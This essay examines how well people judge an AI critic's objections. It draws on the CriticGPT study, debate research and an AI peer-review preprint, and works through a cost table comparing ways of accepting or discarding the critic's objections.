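Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a preprint by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, in which three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's 87% of the time. An AI judge preferred the AI's review in every pair. The editors rated quality against set criteria, but their preference for a review does not show how many of its objections were true.

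People may also be too generous to their own objections. OpenAI's contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. Trouche and colleagues studied a similar leniency in how people judge their own arguments. This suggests that a person who objects to an AI's output should not be the only one to judge the objection.

### How often people accept a false objection

The best evidence from OpenAI's study is indirect. Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT contained more invented problems and trivial complaints than critiques people wrote alone, so the contractors probably let some of CriticGPT's bad objections through, though they removed others.

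McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

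The researchers take this to confirm that CriticGPT found real errors that people had missed, and it probably did find many. But the result would look the same if its critiques had misled some contractors into thinking good answers were bad. The 24% also covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and those may already have been worse than the rest. Someone would have to check independently which answers were faulty to tell these explanations apart.

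The debate research gives a more direct, though rough, estimate of how often false objections persuade people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges gave up a correct first answer about half the time when a single adviser argued against it. Those judges were weighing an extended argument about a COVID-19 claim, and programmers reading a comment on a line of code may be harder to fool. Researchers could measure how often AI critics' false objections persuade reviewers by mixing false objections with real ones, just as they plant errors to measure detection.

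The rate matters because a person who only accepts or deletes objections can't catch errors the critic missed. In a hypothetical AI report of 100 claims, 20 are wrong. The critic objects to 18 of the wrong claims and 24 of the right ones. As in the earlier example, a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm.

| | Wrong claims caught (of 20) | Right claims rejected (of 80) | Total cost, in false alarms |
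|---|---|---|---|
| Company accepts every objection | 18 | 24 | 34 |
| Person accepts 95% of sound objections and 40% of false ones | 17.1 | 9.6 | 24.1 |
| Person accepts 95% of both | 17.1 | 22.8 | 37.3 |
| Person accepts 70% of sound objections and 10% of false ones | 12.6 | 2.4 | 39.4 |

The first person improves on the critic by deleting many false objections and few sound ones. The second can't tell false objections from sound ones, and makes the result slightly worse by deleting a few of each. The third recognises nearly all the false objections but dismisses too many sound ones, which does more harm than accepting everything the critic said. But if a missed error did no more harm than a false alarm, the third person would do best, with a total harm of 9.8 compared with 26 for the critic alone.

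According to Geekweek, Rust suggests that people should concentrate on a study's originality and how it fits into wider research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* provides some support for this. It describes AI agents that reviewed 72 student projects and reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. But the *BMJ*'s reviewers also had particular trouble with errors concerning a study's context, so people can't be relied on to supply whatever an AI critic lacks.

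A person's verdict cannot always settle a disagreement with an AI critic either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also cites a comparison of an AI agent with a human audit on 340 statistical claims. The two agreed on 86% of the claims. A third check resolved the rest and found that both had made mistakes.
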